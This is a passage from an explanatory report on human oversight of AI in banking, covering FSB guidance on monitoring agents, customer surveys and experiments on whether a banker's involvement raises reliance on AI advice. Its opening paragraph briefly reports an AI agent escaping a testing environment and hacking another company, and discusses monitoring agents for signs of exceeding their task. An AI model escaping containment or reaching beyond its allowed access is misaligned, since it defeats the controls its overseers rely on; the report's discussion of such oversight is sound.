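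An agent might also get around its limits. Reuters mentions that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A written rule that forbids an agent from opening a database is therefore weaker protection than withholding the password.

Once the agent is in use, the bank monitors what it does and what happens to customers. Failed payments, overdrafts and complaints may reveal a problem that no single transaction would. The FSB also wants firms to record the agent's important intermediate steps and look for signs that it is exceeding its task, such as reading far more customer records than it needs. The people monitoring the agent should not be the ones who built it. Some of the monitoring may have to be continuous and done by software. If the results get worse, the bank can require human approval again, restrict the agent to simpler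 tasks or stop it. Partial restrictions may avoid some of the harm the Consortium feared from a kill switch, since bills would still get paid.

Finally, the bank makes a named executive responsible for the arrangement. She must be able to explain why the bank released the agent, who set its limits and what staff did when the complaints began. Under the FSB's draft, firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. Unlike a clerk, the executive can pay for more tests, lower the payment limit or cancel the supplier's contract. The person responsible then has the power to prevent the failure, which Elish found was not the case at Three Mile Island.

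Even so, she too could be blamed for failures she had little power to prevent. Her supplier may tell her little about its model, and a board eager for savings may ignore her warnings. Her name on a document would then protect customers no more than the clerk's signature did. As with human review, whether the arrangement works depends on the actual powers of the person responsible.

The FSB's draft guidance suggested adapting human resources controls to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". The final guidance dropped the idea and warned that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A bank can discipline an employee, who may fear for her job or refuse an improper order. It can't count on any of this with an agent, so responsibility has to stay with people.

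Monitoring outcomes can miss unusual individual cases, a weakness that better technology won't easily remove. The German couple with the severance letter were one such case. A bank could have excellent figures for defaults and complaints and still refuse them, so they need someone to look at their file. The FSB's list of oversight methods includes a right for customers to appeal, such as when a bank denies a loan. System-wide accountability can therefore be combined with review on appeal, but it can't replace it.

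### Whether customers would value it

A customer can see a banker, but she will probably never hear of the executive responsible for an AI system or read the system's test results. Supporters of human oversight can therefore accept that system-wide accountability makes AI safer but doubt that it makes customers trust AI more. A bank that replaced its advisers with better tests might offer a more trustworthy service that fewer people are willing to use.

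Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, hopes to avoid this. His June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, addressed how firms should introduce agents. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) quotes him as saying that investors will be wary of delegating important decisions to systems they don't understand. He wanted firms to keep clear who is accountable and to build suitable human oversight into their agents, so that consumers feel confident enough to use them. That is plausible, but he mentions accountability and oversight together, so it is hard to tell which he expects to produce the confidence.

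Breeden's speech, the roundtable summary and the Consortium minutes don't test how customers respond to a named executive. Neither does the experiment by Yang and colleagues, which compared an AI alone with an AI and a banker. A field experiment would be the most convincing way to find out, but the central papers reviewed by Mirabile and colleagues don't include one.

A bank could run such a test fairly simply by offering the same automated advice to three groups of customers. It would tell the first group that a banker checks each recommendation, the second that a named executive answers for the system and independent staff test it, and the third only that the advice is automated. The bank would have to keep each promise. It could then compare how often customers in each group followed the advice, and ask them separately how far they trusted it. The bank could also promise a fourth group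 compensation for its mistakes, which some customers may value more than knowing which executive is responsible.

Large investors and regulators might respond differently. They can ask for test results and question the executive in person, so accountability that a borrower can't see could still affect a pension fund's decision to invest. A bank couldn't infer much about one group from evidence about the other.

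### Where the views part

Supporters of human oversight and critics who worry about false reassurance disagree less about behaviour than they appear to. Both expect people to follow AI more readily when a person is involved, which is why the critics worry. A rise in reliance would be evidence against the view that customers don't care who checks the advice, but it wouldn't show that the reassurance was justified.

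Supporters also expect borrowers to find a decision fairer if a person considered their case. A critic can reply that borrowers may care more about consistent rules, or about getting an explanation and a chance to appeal. It may also matter whether the person could have changed the result or only signed off on it.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether human review improves decisions. If reviewers correct many more errors than they introduce, Green's objection is much weaker, at least for the kind of decision they review. Otherwise, making reviewers more visible to customers would worsen the problem he describes.

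In fast markets, even reviewers who improve decisions may act too late. Supporters can answer that firms should delay the few actions that could do serious damage until a person approves them. This works only if the firm can identify those actions in advance and the market does not move too far while the agent waits for approval.

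## What customers and firms say they want

Few customers get to choose between an AI that a banker checks and the same AI without the banker, so companies and regulators use surveys to ask what they would prefer. Many respondents say they want humans involved, but they mean very different things by it. Someone who wants to phone a person when an app goes wrong may not care whether a banker decided her mortgage application.

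Surveys tend not to distinguish between four wishes: to reach a human, to have a human decide, to have a human check the AI's work, and to have errors reversed. A bank could grant any of these without the others. For example, it could let software decide every loan application and still have people answer the phone.

### Which wish each question measures

The best recent American evidence comes from Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026). NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 4,073 adults for it in September and October 2025, using a panel recruited from randomly selected households. The margin of error is about two percentage points. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,158 adults in Great Britain online on 10 October 2025. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned an online survey of 5,026 people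 with bank accounts in April 2026 and published the results in its *AI Consumer Research*.

The table sorts some of their questions by the wish they come closest to measuring.

| Wish | What people responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a human | Human support when choosing a provider (YouGov) | 83% call it important |
| Reach a human | Speaking to a person at any time to override or stop an AI agent (Consumer Reports) | 47% would be more comfortable |
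| Have a human decide | A right to opt out of AI decisions on major financial matters (Consumer Reports) | 77% in favour |
| Have a human decide | Approving each of an agent's actions themselves (Consumer Reports) | 45% would be more comfortable |
| Have a human check | Another person reviewing an agent's decision before it is final (Consumer Reports) | 32% would be more comfortable |
| Have a human check | Human review after an AI makes an error (Consumer Reports) | 48% want it |
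| Have errors reversed | Easily undoing anything an agent does (Consumer Reports) | 43% would be more comfortable |
| Have errors reversed | Clear rules that protect them if something goes wrong (FCA) | 32% put it in their top three reasons to use AI |

The four results about comfort with agents come from a single Consumer Reports question, which asked what, if anything, would make people "more comfortable with AI agents making financial decisions" for them. Respondents could choose any number of answers. The share who wanted to approve each action themselves was 13 percentage points higher than the share who wanted someone else to review it. Many customers seem to want control for themselves more than supervision by an employee. A quarter said nothing would make them comfortable.

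Banks quote figures like YouGov's 83% when they defend human oversight, but a call centre would meet the demand it measures. YouGov also found that 61% would be likely to switch if their provider "removed human support and became fully digital". That question combines two changes, so some of these people may only want to keep their branch.

Wanting a right to opt out is closer to wanting a human decision, although Consumer Reports didn't say who would decide instead or how long it would take. People can easily support a right that has no drawbacks for them and that they may never use.

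When asked about an AI that wrongly denied someone a loan or charged a fee, 44% of respondents wanted "any necessary corrections", slightly fewer than the 48% who wanted a human to review the decision. Most Americans would presumably want a mistaken refusal corrected. Some probably assumed that a reviewer would do this, and others may have ticked only a box or two. The percentages are therefore a better guide to which answers are more popular than to how many people want each thing.

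Consumer Reports asked people what would increase their trust in a financial company's use of AI. The most common answers were being able to opt out (53%), independent audits (51%) and a simple way to dispute or appeal decisions (50%). Human review was not among the options, so the survey can't show whether it would have been more popular. But the audit result suggests that customers don't care only about safeguards that let them deal with a person, since about half said that testing by outsiders, which they would never see, would make them trust the company more.

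The FCA's respondents also put other factors ahead of human contact when they ranked up to three that would make them more likely to use AI for their money. Protective rules came first, closely followed by a proven record of accuracy (30%). Being able to opt out easily or speak to a human came third (22%), though that option combined two different preferences. Protection may matter so much because people are unsure whether they have any. Only 40% knew they would have no formal way to complain if they followed investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot and it went wrong.

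Commercial surveys tend to report more demand for humans. In Attest's *Consumers speak up on AI in financial services*, 59% of British respondents wanted the option to speak to a person at any time. Attest sells survey research, and its article gives neither a sample size nor dates. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* covers a survey for TD Bank in which 48% said human review of AI-generated guidance would increase their confidence. Few surveys ask about human review this clearly, but TD has an interest in the answer because it employs people who could do the reviewing. The research firm CI lists easy access to a person and human review of decisions as separate things that make customers more willing to deal with AI.

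### Fraud alerts, loans, advice and trades

People are much more comfortable with AI that monitors their accounts than with AI that decides their loan applications. In the Consumer Reports survey, 62% were at least somewhat comfortable with AI that flags possible fraud and freezes accounts if needed, but only 20% said the same of AI that approves or denies mortgages. Part of the reason is probably that a false fraud alert is usually a nuisance, while a mistaken refusal can keep someone from buying a house.

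People's experiences with AI are less negative than these figures suggest. Of those who knew they had received an automated credit decision, 37% felt positive about it and 34% negative, though some may have been judging whether they got the loan. For fraud alerts, 70% felt positive. Customer service chatbots were the only use where more people felt negative than positive. Consumer Reports, which promotes its own standard for AI in consumer finance, writes in its summary that most people report negative experiences with AI, but its figures don't support that.

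Consumer Reports asked people how far they would trust financial companies to use AI responsibly for various tasks. About 39% would at least somewhat trust companies to use it to evaluate loan applications and "help decide" on them, compared with about 35% for using it to make the decisions. The gap should be wider if having a human decide mattered enormously to people, but the wording doesn't mention a human, and respondents could easily have missed the difference among nine similar tasks.

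Surveys of British adults differ widely on how comfortable people are with AI financial advice. YouGov found that 19% were comfortable receiving AI-generated financial advice and 60% were uncomfortable, while Attest found 43% comfortable with AI for investment advice or portfolio management. A difference this large must come mostly from the samples, the wording or the timing.

Americans were also wary of letting AI trade. About 62% would be uncomfortable with an agent that bought and sold investments for them without their approval each time, and 57% with one that moved money between their accounts to avoid fees. An agent that applied for a loan or credit card when it judged that they needed one would make 74% uncomfortable. None of these scenarios included the customer's approval, so the results can't show how much approval would reduce discomfort.

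The FCA's survey showed each person one of five services in three versions. In the first, the AI made suggestions, and the customer decided and acted. In the second, the AI could act but had to ask permission each time. In the third, it acted by itself within rules the customer had set and told them afterwards. 36% said they would definitely or probably use the first version, 30% the second and 20% the third.

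| Service | AI suggests | AI acts with permission | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |

The AI can do much the same things in the second and third versions, but only the second requires the customer's permission. Removing that requirement put off about a third of the people who would have used the service. It made the most difference for insurance and the least for moving money, which few people wanted to hand over in the first place. Willingness also fell between the first version and the second, although the customer had the final say in both. Some people evidently dislike giving an AI the power to act even when they can refuse every action.

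The human in the loop was the customer, so this is still not a test of a banker's oversight. Everyone also saw the versions in the same order, which may have exaggerated the drop, since someone who has just read about an AI that asks permission is more likely to notice when the next one doesn't.

### Age and growing use

Young people are more willing than older people to use AI for their money, but they too prefer an AI that asks permission. Among 18- to 24-year-olds in the FCA's survey, 40% would use an AI that asked permission and 27% would use one that acted alone. For people aged 75 and over, the figures were 14% and 7%. Older people seem keener on human review. In the US, 56% of those aged 60 and over wanted a human to review an AI's error, compared with 44% of younger adults.

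The youngest adults aren't always the most comfortable with AI. Attest found that in the US, people aged 25 to 44 were the most comfortable, while those aged 18 to 24 were less enthusiastic. In Britain, its youngest respondents were more uncomfortable than average about AI deciding on loans, perhaps because they have short credit histories and more reason to fear a refusal.

AI use has grown quickly, but it is unclear by how much. Customer Experience Dive (2026) reports that the share of consumers in TD's surveys who used AI to help with their finances rose from 10% to 55% in a year. In April 2026, however, the FCA found that only 16% used it for tasks such as budgeting or reviewing investments. The surveys cover different countries and define use differently, and TD's increase is so large that a change in the question may explain part of it.

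It is hard to tell whether people care less about human involvement as they get used to AI. An earlier YouGov survey, *Here's what Britons are saying about AI's role in finance*, found that 28% trusted AI to manage day-to-day finances and 21% trusted it for long-term planning. The 19% who were comfortable with AI advice in October 2025 don't necessarily show a decline, because comfort with advice isn't the same as trust in planning.

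Among people in the FCA's sample who had used AI for any purpose, 40% would use a financial service that asked permission and 28% would use one that acted alone. Both figures are higher than for the whole sample, but the gap between them is also wider, at 12 points compared with ten. Familiarity with AI may make people more willing to use it but no more willing to give up the final say. Alternatively, people who already liked AI may have been the ones who tried it.

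Wealthier investors appear to use AI heavily but still prefer advisers. HSBC's *The Trust Threshold* (2026) reports that 73% of affluent investors in ten markets used AI for finance and investment, but only 12% called it the most influential factor in their last investment decision. Younger investors consistently preferred AI and advisers working together. Ipsos surveyed 9,993 people for the bank in January and February 2026, all with at least $100,000 to invest. HSBC sells the advice that its respondents said they valued, and its Hong Kong announcement (HSBC, 2026) quotes an executive who says clients still want a trusted human in the room and adds, "That's our job at HSBC."

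Consultants can have the opposite incentive. *How Consumers Use AI To Achieve Financial Goals*, written by Lasater-Wille, Chavez and colleagues for the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, draws on the firm's survey of 1,000 Americans. It concludes that consumers want to use AI and just need a viable way to do so. In the Consumer Reports survey, 42% felt negative about the growing use of AI in financial services and 18% felt positive.

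### What firms and regulators say

Financial firms are more likely than regulators to say they worry about losing human oversight. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed financial firms, AI vendors and regulators about the most serious risks between October 2025 and January 2026. "Loss of human oversight & collective forgetting" was chosen by 55% of financial firms, 51% of AI vendors and 42% of regulators.

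Collective forgetting means that an organisation's staff no longer remember how to do a job by hand. A bank might choose this answer because it fears that nobody could process payments manually if the system failed in a crisis. That is a good reason to keep trained staff, but has little to do with whether customers trust an AI more when a banker checks it. The firms also took part voluntarily, and smaller ones made up a relatively large share of the sample.

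Regulators worried more than firms about gaps in governance, accountability and control (50% against 33%) and about models that nobody can explain (56% against 37%). This fits some officials' recent preference for making someone responsible for the whole system, but regulators still want people to understand individual models. Bénédicte Nolens and Jack Lee of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describe workshops on a project to build tools for explaining AI. The supervisors and financial firms who attended said such tools should strengthen human judgement rather than replace it.

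Firms are more willing to express concern about AI than to accept responsibility for the harm it causes. When asked who should be primarily accountable for that harm, 38% of regulators but only 18% of firms chose the regulated financial institution. Firms most often said accountability should be decided case by case. Customers' views are closer to the regulators'. When Consumer Reports asked who should be most responsible if an agent caused them harm without their specific approval, 33% chose the financial company that provided it and 6% chose themselves.

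Concern about oversight does not guarantee that firms do much of it. In the Cambridge survey, 65% of the 263 firms that answered a question about bias said they did not monitor their AI models for it.

### Why a stated wish is weak evidence

Hiring people to review a bank's AI guidance may not raise customers' trust, even if 48% of customers say human review would make them more confident. Those customers are predicting how they would feel about a service they haven't used. In practice, they may not notice the reviewers, or they may already trust the bank enough to follow the AI's advice.

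The surveys also didn't require people to choose between human review and lower costs. Having an employee read every recommendation could make lower costs harder to achieve, and 44% of respondents to a Consumer Reports survey included lower costs among the improvements to financial services that mattered most to them. Delay might bother customers less, since only 18% included faster decisions.

Many customers seem to manage without a human. In the FCA's survey, 78% of those who used AI when choosing investments compared its advice with other information, but only 13% spoke to a real person at a financial company. Because they had chosen to use AI, they may be less attached to human advice than most people. Among AI users, 31% agreed that not having to discuss financial difficulties with another person would be a benefit.

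A better survey would change only one thing about a service. All respondents could read that an AI recommends investments and see the same record of its accuracy. A random half would read that a bank employee checks each recommendation, and the rest that nobody does. Respondents would then say how much of £5,000 they would let the service invest. Because both groups would have the same information about accuracy, any difference in their answers would come from the employee's presence, not from a belief that she improves the results. The amount would also measure trust more closely than a question about comfort, since it shows how far people would depend on the service.

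A follow-up could charge for the employee's check. Some people would see the checked service at no extra cost, others at £2 or £5 a month. If most chose it when it was free but hardly anyone did at £2, the bank would learn that customers like human review but don't value it much. Other versions could replace the check with a phone line, a human decision or a guaranteed refund for mistakes, to measure demand for each of the four separately.

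Even then, people who entrust an imaginary £5,000 to an AI lose nothing if it invests badly.

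## Whether investors follow AI advice more when a banker is involved

In autumn 2021, Yang and colleagues recruited customers at two branches of a German savings bank, who had to decide whether to follow an AI's advice on ten personal loans. For each loan, they could invest €100 or keep it. Each customer was paid €10 for taking part, and at least one in ten would also receive the actual proceeds of one randomly chosen decision. The 20 winners got about €108 on average. Customers weren't investing their own money, but a bad decision could still cost them the full €100.

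Customers followed the advice more often when a banker had helped produce it. It is much less clear why they did, or whether they benefited.

### How the bankers changed the AI's advice

The loans came from a large lending website and had all ended, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. They trained a neural network on about a million of these loans, using each loan's amount, term, interest rate, monthly instalment and purpose, and the borrower's income and occupation. The network correctly predicted whether the borrower would default for 73% of the loans that were not in its training data. It rated each loan's risk from 1 to 7 and recommended investing if the expected payoff was higher than that of keeping the money.

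In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans from a set of 24. They rated the risk and made a recommendation, then saw the AI's risk rating and could revise both. The researchers held back the AI's recommendation so the bankers couldn't copy it. Each banker earned €10 for a correct recommendation on two randomly chosen loans, one from before they saw the AI's rating and one from after.

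The bankers agreed with the AI's recommendation on about 59% of loans before they saw its rating and 70% afterwards, so they took it seriously without deferring to it. Their final recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues fairly conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice, but the bankers didn't improve it either. This study covered only 24 loans, so other studies of loan officers who correct an AI are better evidence on whether bankers affect the quality of its advice.

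The researchers then chose ten of the loans to show to customers. For each loan, customers in the banker groups saw the bankers' most common final answer but read that it came from a single bank manager. A single banker's answers are probably less steady than the most common answers of several, so customers of a real service might get more erratic advice.

| Borrower and purpose | Interest rate | AI's risk rating and advice | Bankers' rating and advice, with AI | Outcome |
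|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, business loan | 18.25% | 6, don't invest | 5, don't invest | Repaid |
| Engineer, credit card debt | 7.26% | 2, invest | 2, invest | Repaid |
| Sales worker, car loan | 5.32% | 1, invest | 1, invest | Repaid |
| Engineer, debt consolidation | 10.99% | 3, invest | 4, invest | Repaid |
| Care worker, credit card debt | 9.99% | 3, invest | 5, invest | Defaulted |
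| Truck driver, credit card debt | 21.99% | 6, don't invest | 6, don't invest | Defaulted |
| Self-employed, debt consolidation | 15.41% | 5, don't invest | 5, don't invest | Defaulted |
| Care worker, renovations | 19.99% | 4, invest | 5, don't invest | Repaid |
| Engineer, renovations | 15.99% | 5, don't invest | 4, invest | Repaid |
| Team leader, credit card debt | 7.69% | 2, invest | 5, invest | Repaid |

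The AI and the bankers were each right about seven of the ten loans. The bankers changed two of the AI's recommendations. They rightly told customers to lend to the engineer who was renovating, but wrongly told them not to lend to the care worker who was also renovating.

### What the customers did

Customers first made all ten decisions alone, then received advice and decided again. The researchers left out seven people who gave the same answer for every loan, which left 130. Of these, 45 learned that their advice came from an AI. Another 42 learned that it came from a bank manager who had worked with an AI and had the final say. The other 43 got the same advice as those 42 but read only that it came from a bank manager.

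Final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often in the banker-with-AI group than in the AI-only group, after adjustment for differences between customers and loans. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few customers, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 25 points.

A simpler comparison uses only the four loans on which both groups saw identical advice. In the AI-only group, 69% of decisions agreed with the advice before investors heard it, and 68% did afterwards. In the banker-with-AI group, agreement rose from 66% to 79%. So on these loans, the advice had no overall effect when it came from the AI alone, but raised agreement by nearly 14 points when it came from a banker.

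The banker's effect was 21.3 points for loans the adviser rated as riskier and 9.4 points for safer loans, where it was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that risk makes a difference, because both estimates are rough and the gap between them could be partly due to chance.

Customers followed "banker with AI" less often than "banker", by 5.4 points, but this could also be chance. Yang and colleagues infer that customers weren't attracted by the idea of two advisers with complementary skills, because then mentioning the AI should have increased their reliance. The data make a large increase unlikely, but mentioning the AI may have reduced reliance, perhaps by as much as 13 points. Since the "banker" had in fact used the AI too, the study can't show how often customers would have followed a banker's unaided advice.

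### Which loans the result depends on

The advice to the two main groups differed on six of the ten loans, in the risk rating, the recommendation or both. The researchers' statistical model therefore gives a loan a separate baseline for each version of the advice. This is sensible, but if only one group saw a version, the model can't separate the effect of the banker from the effect of the advice. The 15.5-point estimate therefore comes essentially from the four loans with identical advice, and the estimate from those four alone is 13.6 points.

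Two of the four loans, the truck driver's and the self-employed borrower's debt consolidation, counted as riskier, and the advice for both was not to invest. The other two counted as safer, and the advice for both was to invest. So the larger effect for riskier loans may have little to do with risk. Customers may listen to a banker more when she advises against an investment than when she recommends one.

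The descriptions of the advisers differed in more than the banker's presence. Customers who had a banker read that her commission gave her no reason to mislead them, whereas the AI-only group read nothing about incentives. The banker-with-AI group also read that the banker could combine her expertise with the AI's information to give a more accurate assessment. Some customers in that group may have followed the advice because the bank had told them it was better.

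These customers had also come to a branch in person, and people who like dealing with humans are more likely to do that. Their average age was 45. The fieldwork took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when many of them had probably never asked an AI for advice. A bank that serves younger customers through an app in 2026 shouldn't expect the same 15 points.

### The online experiment and the role of comfort

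Yang and colleagues ran their online experiment in summer 2024 to remove some of these problems. Both groups saw the bankers' version of the advice on all ten loans, with the same stated accuracy and without the promise about commissions. The banker still had an effect, but it was smaller, at 7.1 points after adjustment, with a plausible range of about 1 to 13.

The drop from 15.5 points to 7.1 could be chance. The promise about commissions may also have contributed to the larger effect at the bank, or people may have become more used to AI. The stakes were lower too, at 75 pence per loan. Still, 7.1 is the better estimate of the effect of the word "banker" alone, because the two groups differed in little else. That figure is an average across participants. Those who felt unsure of their own decisions followed the banker 10.6 points more often than the AI, while for those who felt surer the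 difference was only two points and not significant.

Yang and colleagues explain their results with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from psychology. It holds that a message can persuade by a central route, where people weigh its content and quality, or a peripheral route, where they respond to cues such as who delivers it and how that makes them feel. The researchers argue that the banker influences investors mainly by the peripheral route, because she makes nervous investors more comfortable.

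Their best evidence is the rise in emotional trust among unsure participants, because people with more emotional trust also followed the advice more. Higher emotional trust accounted for about four percentage points of extra reliance among unsure participants and none among confident ones.

Emotional trust is a plausible explanation for the banker's effect, but there are three reasons to doubt it. The researchers tested five possible channels and found support only for emotional trust, so a chance finding is more likely than if they had tested one. They also asked about trust after participants had made their final decisions, so some participants may have said they felt comfortable with the banker's advice because they had just followed it. Finally, adding emotional trust to the model reduced the banker's effect only from 7.1 points to 5.9, leaving most of it unexplained.

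The study also didn't rule out the central route. The estimated rise in cognitive trust was about as large as the rise in emotional trust, and cognitive trust was measured too poorly to exclude a real effect. Participants expected a banker with an AI to be right 76% of the time and an AI alone to be right 69% of the time. Those guesses didn't explain the gap online, where everyone then learned the true figure. Nobody corrected any such beliefs at the bank, so they may have affected the results there.

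The distinction matters to a bank because customers who respond to comfort could follow bad advice as readily as good advice when a banker reassures them. Customers who respond to quality should stop caring whether a banker is involved once they learn that the banker doesn't make the advice more accurate.

### Whether following more advice leaves investors better off

Suppose a banker's involvement raises the share of decisions that follow the advice by d. Each extra decision is one that would otherwise have gone the other way, since there are only two options, to invest or not. If the advice on those decisions is right with probability q, then a share dq of all decisions changes from wrong to right, and a share d(1 − q) changes from right to wrong. The change in correct decisions is

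d × q − d × (1 − q) = d(2q − 1).

With the bank's d of 0.155, the share of correct decisions rises by 6.2 percentage points if the advice is right 70% of the time (q = 0.7) and falls by 3.1 points if it is right only 40% of the time. The banker improves decisions if q is above one half and worsens them if it is below, however comfortable she makes people feel. With the smaller effect from the online experiment, 70% accuracy raises the share by only 2.8 points.

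In this formula, q is the accuracy of the advice on the decisions that the banker changes, which may differ from the adviser's overall accuracy. If customers override advice mainly when it looks wrong, and a banker persuades them not to, then q could be well below 70%. The savings bank study can't show whether this happens, because the advice happened to be right on all four of the loans that determine its main estimate. For those loans q was 1, so any increase in reliance was bound to produce better decisions. The online experiment gave every participant wrong advice on three loans, but the published results divide the loans by risk, not by whether the advice was right.

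This also changes how to interpret the study's most striking claim. Yang and colleagues report that final payoffs were about 45% higher in the banker-with-AI group, and they describe this in their *Management Science* abstract as "higher material welfare" for consumers.

The 45% figure comes from an analysis of the logarithm of each payoff, which gives total losses heavy weight. On that scale, keeping €100 scores 4.6, losing it scores zero, and more than doubling it scores only 5.4. The reported gain is about what would result if customers avoided a total loss in eight more of every hundred decisions and nothing else changed. This is a useful gain, particularly for a cautious saver, but it doesn't mean that people had 45% more money.

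The advice wasn't especially good financially. Following all of the AI's recommendations would have left a customer with about €107 per loan, compared with about €111 for following the bankers' and about €112 for investing in all ten loans. Across all three groups, the average payoff fell from €115 before customers received advice to €111 afterwards. Both advisers had recommended against the self-employed borrower's business loan, which turned €100 into €231. But the advice made results less variable, so customers took less risk in exchange for earning less on average.

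The formula for correct decisions also counts all mistakes equally, though some lose more money than others. If a loan pays 10% a year for three years, an investor who lends €100 gains €33 if the borrower repays and loses the €100 if he defaults. Following a recommendation to invest therefore makes money on average only if it is right more than 75% of the time, while a warning not to invest needs to be right only 25% of the time. At 70% accuracy, customers are better off financially when a banker makes warnings more persuasive, but they can lose money when the banker makes recommendations to invest more persuasive, even if their share of correct decisions rises.

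### Trusting the adviser without taking the advice

An experiment from the savings banks' university in Bonn and RWTH Aachen University found almost the opposite. For *In Design and Humans we Trust?*, Breuer, Breuer and Renerken asked 219 people, mostly students, to divide an imaginary €50,000 among funds or shares, and paid them according to the results. Of these, 135 used a robo-adviser alone. The other 84 met an experienced bank employee by video. She shared her screen, typed their answers into the same software and read out its recommendation as her own. She kept mostly to a script and didn't mention that the recommendation came entirely from the software.

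Participants' overall trust was 0.43 points higher on a five-point scale with the bank employee than without her, after adjustment for their characteristics. Using a model, the researchers estimated that a typical participant had a 61% chance of giving one of the top two trust ratings with the bank employee, compared with 38% without her.

But the participants with a human adviser moved less towards the advice. The researchers measured how much of the original gap between a person's portfolio and the recommended one remained at the end. Someone who ignored the advice scored 1, and someone who adopted it completely scored 0. They report that having a human adviser raised this score by about 16 percentage points. Participants with the human adviser also put a smaller share of their money into risky investments (53% compared with 59%).

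Breuer and colleagues favour betrayal aversion as the explanation. Losing money because a person misled you hurts more than losing it to a machine, so people who dislike uncertainty may protect themselves by following a human less. But the experiment didn't measure fear of betrayal directly, and investors might also have followed the banker less because they found it odd to hear a banker read from a script.

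The evidence that reliance fell is much weaker than the evidence that trust rose. When the researchers adjusted only for basic factors such as age and financial knowledge, the fall was about four points and not significant. It became significant only when they also adjusted for personality and cultural attitudes. The 16-point fall is the estimate for someone who scores zero on their scale of uncertainty avoidance, and their model implies a fall of about 11 points for the average participant. The human and robo groups took part in separate experiments, and everyone in the human group had agreed to a video call, so the groups may have differed from the start.

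Even if the human had no effect on reliance, the result would be a problem for a bank that hopes adding an employee will get more customers to follow its AI. These participants clearly trusted the bank employee more, but that didn't make them more likely to follow her advice. People who trusted their adviser more did tend to accept more of the advice, but the link was too weak to make much difference.

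The savings bank's customers only read about their banker, so she could reassure them without putting social pressure on them. They also faced a yes-or-no choice, whereas the students could move part of the way toward the advice. Either difference could explain why one study found more reliance and the other didn't.

Kumta, Panakaje and Parvin (2026) compared human, AI and hybrid advice on a long-term portfolio and found no difference in overall trust between the three groups. Portfolios improved with every kind of adviser, but more people succeeded with the AI or the hybrid than with the human alone. The study had 93 participants, about 30 per group, so it could have missed a fairly large difference in trust. It was also quasi-experimental, so the groups may not have been comparable. The results give some support to the idea that an AI improves a human's advice, but they don't support the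 idea that involving a human makes people trust an AI more.

### Whether investors avoid algorithms at all

A banker can overcome investors' algorithm aversion only if they have it, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Breuer and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Önkal and co-authors in which people making financial forecasts gave a computer's advice much less weight than a human's. In a later experiment by Tauchert and Mesbah on predicting share prices, people followed advice less when they believed it came from a human. Germann and Merkle let people choose who should advise them on investments and found no preference for a human.

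In the laboratory, many people turn down algorithms that would earn them more money. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors*, gave 160 German students four portfolio tasks. In the simplest, two shares each had an independent, even chance of paying a dividend or nothing. The students' payment fell as the risk of their portfolio rose, so the best choice was one of each share, which had an expected value of €1.25, compared with 63 cents for two of the same share. Students could decide for themselves or hand the task to a robo-adviser that they knew always made the best choice on the available information. They used it only about 40% of the time and earned less as a result.

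The students were choosing between a machine and their own judgment, though, not between a machine and a banker. Some probably thought they could spot a pattern in the past dividends, or enjoyed trying, and they might have ignored a banker too. Half of the students decided on behalf of another participant, who could later ask them to justify their choices. These students took more care than the others but didn't use the robo-adviser more often.

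Savers can also be quite willing to follow AI advice when no human is involved. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven products. The participants then saw a portfolio from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, knowing only that an AI had produced it, and could revise their own. Most (81%) did so, and 95% of those moved towards the AI's portfolio, typically about halfway.

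Given the same information, one model recommended a riskier portfolio than the other. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. They took on more or less risk depending on which model they happened to get, with no detectable change in risk-adjusted returns. Adding a short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference either.

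The study had no human adviser, so it can't show whether a banker would have raised the 37%. But its result makes it hard to argue that investors will use AI advice only if a human endorses it. The models, from spring 2024, are now well out of date, and people may respond differently to better ones. When AI advice has this much influence, a reviewer who noticed that one model was recommending too much risk could be valuable even if no customer knew about her.

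All the Korean savers made the final decision themselves, as did the German bank's customers. A researcher interviewed for Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* notes that people seem more willing to rely on automated advice when they keep some control. For customers, the most important human in the loop may already be themselves, which would leave less for a banker to add.

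People may want more reassurance when they hand over the decision completely. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited money and to decide how much of it an adviser could invest without consulting them. The adviser was a certified human, an ordinary robo-adviser, a robo-adviser certified by an independent agency, or a robo-adviser with a mathematical proof that it would respect the customer's preferences. Participants entrusted more money to the human, but the difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the researchers hadn't predicted it.

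The certificate and the proof had almost no effect on trust either, so firms that replace visible human review with better testing may lose investors' trust. About half of Americans told Consumer Reports that independent audits would increase their trust, but the participants here barely responded to an outside agency's approval. They responded much more to the investment's outcome. Those who learned that it had succeeded trusted the adviser far more than those who learned that it had failed, although a single result reveals little about an adviser's skill.

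If investors want comfort, a firm might try to provide it without paying a human. *Do Robo-Advisors Make Us Better Investors?* (Back, Morana and Spann, 2021) compared a robo-adviser that chatted in ordinary language with a plain button that produced the same recommendations. People were more likely to follow the chatty adviser's advice once they had asked for it, but they asked less often, perhaps because some people dislike asking for help from something that seems like a person. The two effects cancelled out, so the human-like design alone didn't correct people's habit of selling winning shares too early and holding on to losing ones.

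### Advisers who keep clients from leaving

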